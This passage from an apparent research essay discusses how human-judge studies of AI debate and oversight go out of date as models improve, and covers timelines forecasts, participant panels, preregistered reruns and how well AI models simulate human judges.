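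But people do change in some ways. The raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study became much more accurate with practice, and one kind of help that had benefited them early on made no significant difference by the end. The claim that "humans will not" change is safer for attention and memory than for skills and habits, which may shift quickly as people get used to working with AI.

Findings about people paired with a particular model go out of date fastest. Shi and colleagues found that people were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the reverse was true of 15.5%. Suppose a new model gets 90% of the same questions right instead of 65.3%. If people are as accurate as before, and are still right on 36.7% of the questions the model gets wrong, they can now correct it on only 3.7% of all questions, and they are wrong where it is right on 31%. A rule for combining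 their answers with the old model's could now seriously reduce accuracy.

The questions can also become outdated as models improve. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty existing sets of questions and accepted only those on which their screening model scored below 70%. Some of those sets would no longer qualify with a better model. They also lacked the resources to test both kinds of AI help with both of their models, so the drop in useful corrections could come from either the kind of help or the model that gave it. There is little reason to expect the drop to last unless the kind of help caused it.

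The advantage of debate over a single adviser depends on the debaters as well as the judges, but it has persisted across several kinds of debater. Human judges did better with debate when the debaters were students in 2023, AI models in the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o, and Opus 4.5. An early attempt with AI debaters in 2023 found no benefit. The size of the advantage varied a lot, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, debate's repeated lead is roughly what Irving and Askell hoped for when they suggested that rankings of methods might outlast accuracy figures. None of these debaters had been trained at length against human judges, so a debater with that training could still reverse the ranking.

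### Fixed human ability

In his October 2025 keynote, Irving said that human intelligence stays roughly fixed while AI keeps improving. He granted that tools and institutions can greatly extend what people can do, but thought they develop much more slowly than AI.

If human judgement hardly changes, a careful measurement of it this year will still be useful in five years, while findings about an AI model may be out of date in months.

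The gap between judge and debater will keep growing, and a method that works across today's gap may fail across a wider one. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate could lower AI judges' accuracy when the judges were much weaker than the debaters. In their own experiments, the small open models, which were much weaker than Opus 4.5, judged worse after reading debates, but people, who presumably had the largest gap of all, judged better. The team calls its interpretation tentative because it didn't vary the gap deliberately and people differ from small models in many other ways.

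Both conclusions can be right, because findings about the judge should last, while findings about whether the judge is good enough need regular checking. Testing the same human judges with a weak, a medium and a strong debater could show whether the benefit of debate grows or shrinks as debaters improve, which an experiment with a single debater can't show. That trend would be more useful than any single accuracy figure.

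### How much time is left

Forecasters disagree about how much time this research has left to be useful. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to become capable of replacing the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

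If that is right, a three-year study that starts in January 2027 will finish about two years after such systems arrive. By then developers will have made most of the decisions it was meant to inform, whereas a three-month study could still affect those decisions. But the same forecast leaves a 35–65% chance that AI will not have overtaken the experts by 2028, so it doesn't justify abandoning all studies longer than a year. Long studies would also be more useful if AI development slowed down, and clear early evidence that people can't supervise the next systems would be an argument for slowing it down.

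Automation could also speed up research on people, but some studies would speed up more than others. Suppose a study needs ten weeks of design and analysis and two weeks of data collection. If AI cuts the ten weeks to one, the study takes three weeks instead of twelve. A study that follows people for six months still takes more than six months. If AI does most other research very quickly, waiting for data from people could become one of the slowest steps left, which is a reason to start the longest studies first.

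Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to come more slowly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They think the pace will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, though they too expect capabilities to improve quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. If they are right, there is time for multi-year studies of how hospitals or courts supervise AI, and those may be the most valuable kind. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, where developers rely most on human judges.

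Their view answers the objection that too little time is left, but not the objection that findings go out of date. If models keep improving quickly, a three-year study of how people work with one model will be out of date when it ends, however slowly organisations adapt. To avoid this, the study would have to follow the people and the institution through several changes of model.

Irving and Askell also set a goal that suits a short deadline, which is for research on people to narrow the choice of alignment methods rather than find the best one. Developers can then test the remaining candidates once the AI systems exist. If a few quick experiments rule out three of five ways of presenting an argument to a judge, that is useful even if nobody learns which of the other two is better.

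### Panels, platforms and reruns

A standing panel of raters would save much of the work of recruiting and screening people for each study. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check and some others to balance the groups. Researchers would already know which panel members are careful, what they believe and who can join a group at short notice. But panel members would gain practice, and practised raters respond differently to AI help. It would make sense to replace some members regularly and compare the new members with the experienced ones.

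Shared software would help too. Shi and colleagues built their own rating platform because ordinary survey tools couldn't record what they needed. Another team could reuse such a platform with a new model and new questions. Liu and colleagues have released their code, their questionnaire and all 68 debates.

The most direct way to keep findings from going out of date is to write down a study's design and analysis in advance (preregistration) and rerun it on each important new model. This removes many small decisions that take time and can bias a result. Liu and colleagues preregistered their study but still had to settle some details later. Their plan excluded people who failed a comprehension or attention check but didn't define either check. They later dropped 2 people for failing a question about the story and 29 for reading faster than 400 words a minute. A second run could use these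 rules from the start.

Reruns would be cheap. At the pay in that study, paying 260 judges would cost at most $1,300 before fees. But a study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. If researchers ran it on five successive models and the effect never changed, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one run failed to find it. One such failure therefore wouldn't show that the result no longer holds. Researchers could also test the old and new models side by side, which is quick enough to do before the old one is retired. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and the detective-story study collected its data in 14 days.

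### AI models as simulated participants

The fastest way to study people would be to have AI models answer as participants would, which could give researchers thousands of answers in an afternoon. Two of the debate experiments allow a rough check on how well this works, although neither team set out to test it.

Liu and colleagues used six AI models to screen their altered debates. The rhetoric that passed did move people in the intended direction, but the models' verdicts were a poor guide to the size of the shift. The published verdicts imply an average shift of about 25 points, compared with 8.6 for people. Part of that difference arises because the team selected the debates using these same verdicts. But the models also disagreed widely, with an implied shift of 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team had planned a formal comparison of human and AI judges but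 left it out of the paper.

Carro and colleagues instructed half of their AI judges to hold true general beliefs and half to hold false ones, roughly the same split as among their human participants. The table shows how often each kind of judge was right before and after reading a debate. The figures for people are approximate and combine everyone who read a debate and then answered the same question again.

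| Judge | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 59% | about +10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% | +9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 53.8% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% | −1.5 |

A team that simulated its participants with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have got almost exactly the right answer, but a team that used Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that debate is useless. Choosing the newest model wouldn't have helped, because GPT-4o matched people more closely than GPT-5.2 did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more closely than Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers can tell which simulation to believe only by comparing it with human results, and they would need new human results whenever they changed the model or the task.

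Models trained to imitate survey participants might do better than these, which had only a short instruction. For now, simulated participants are most useful before the real study, for finding confusing instructions or discarding material that has no effect. They are least useful for studying complementarity, because an AI playing the person is likely to miss the same mistakes as the AI it is checking.
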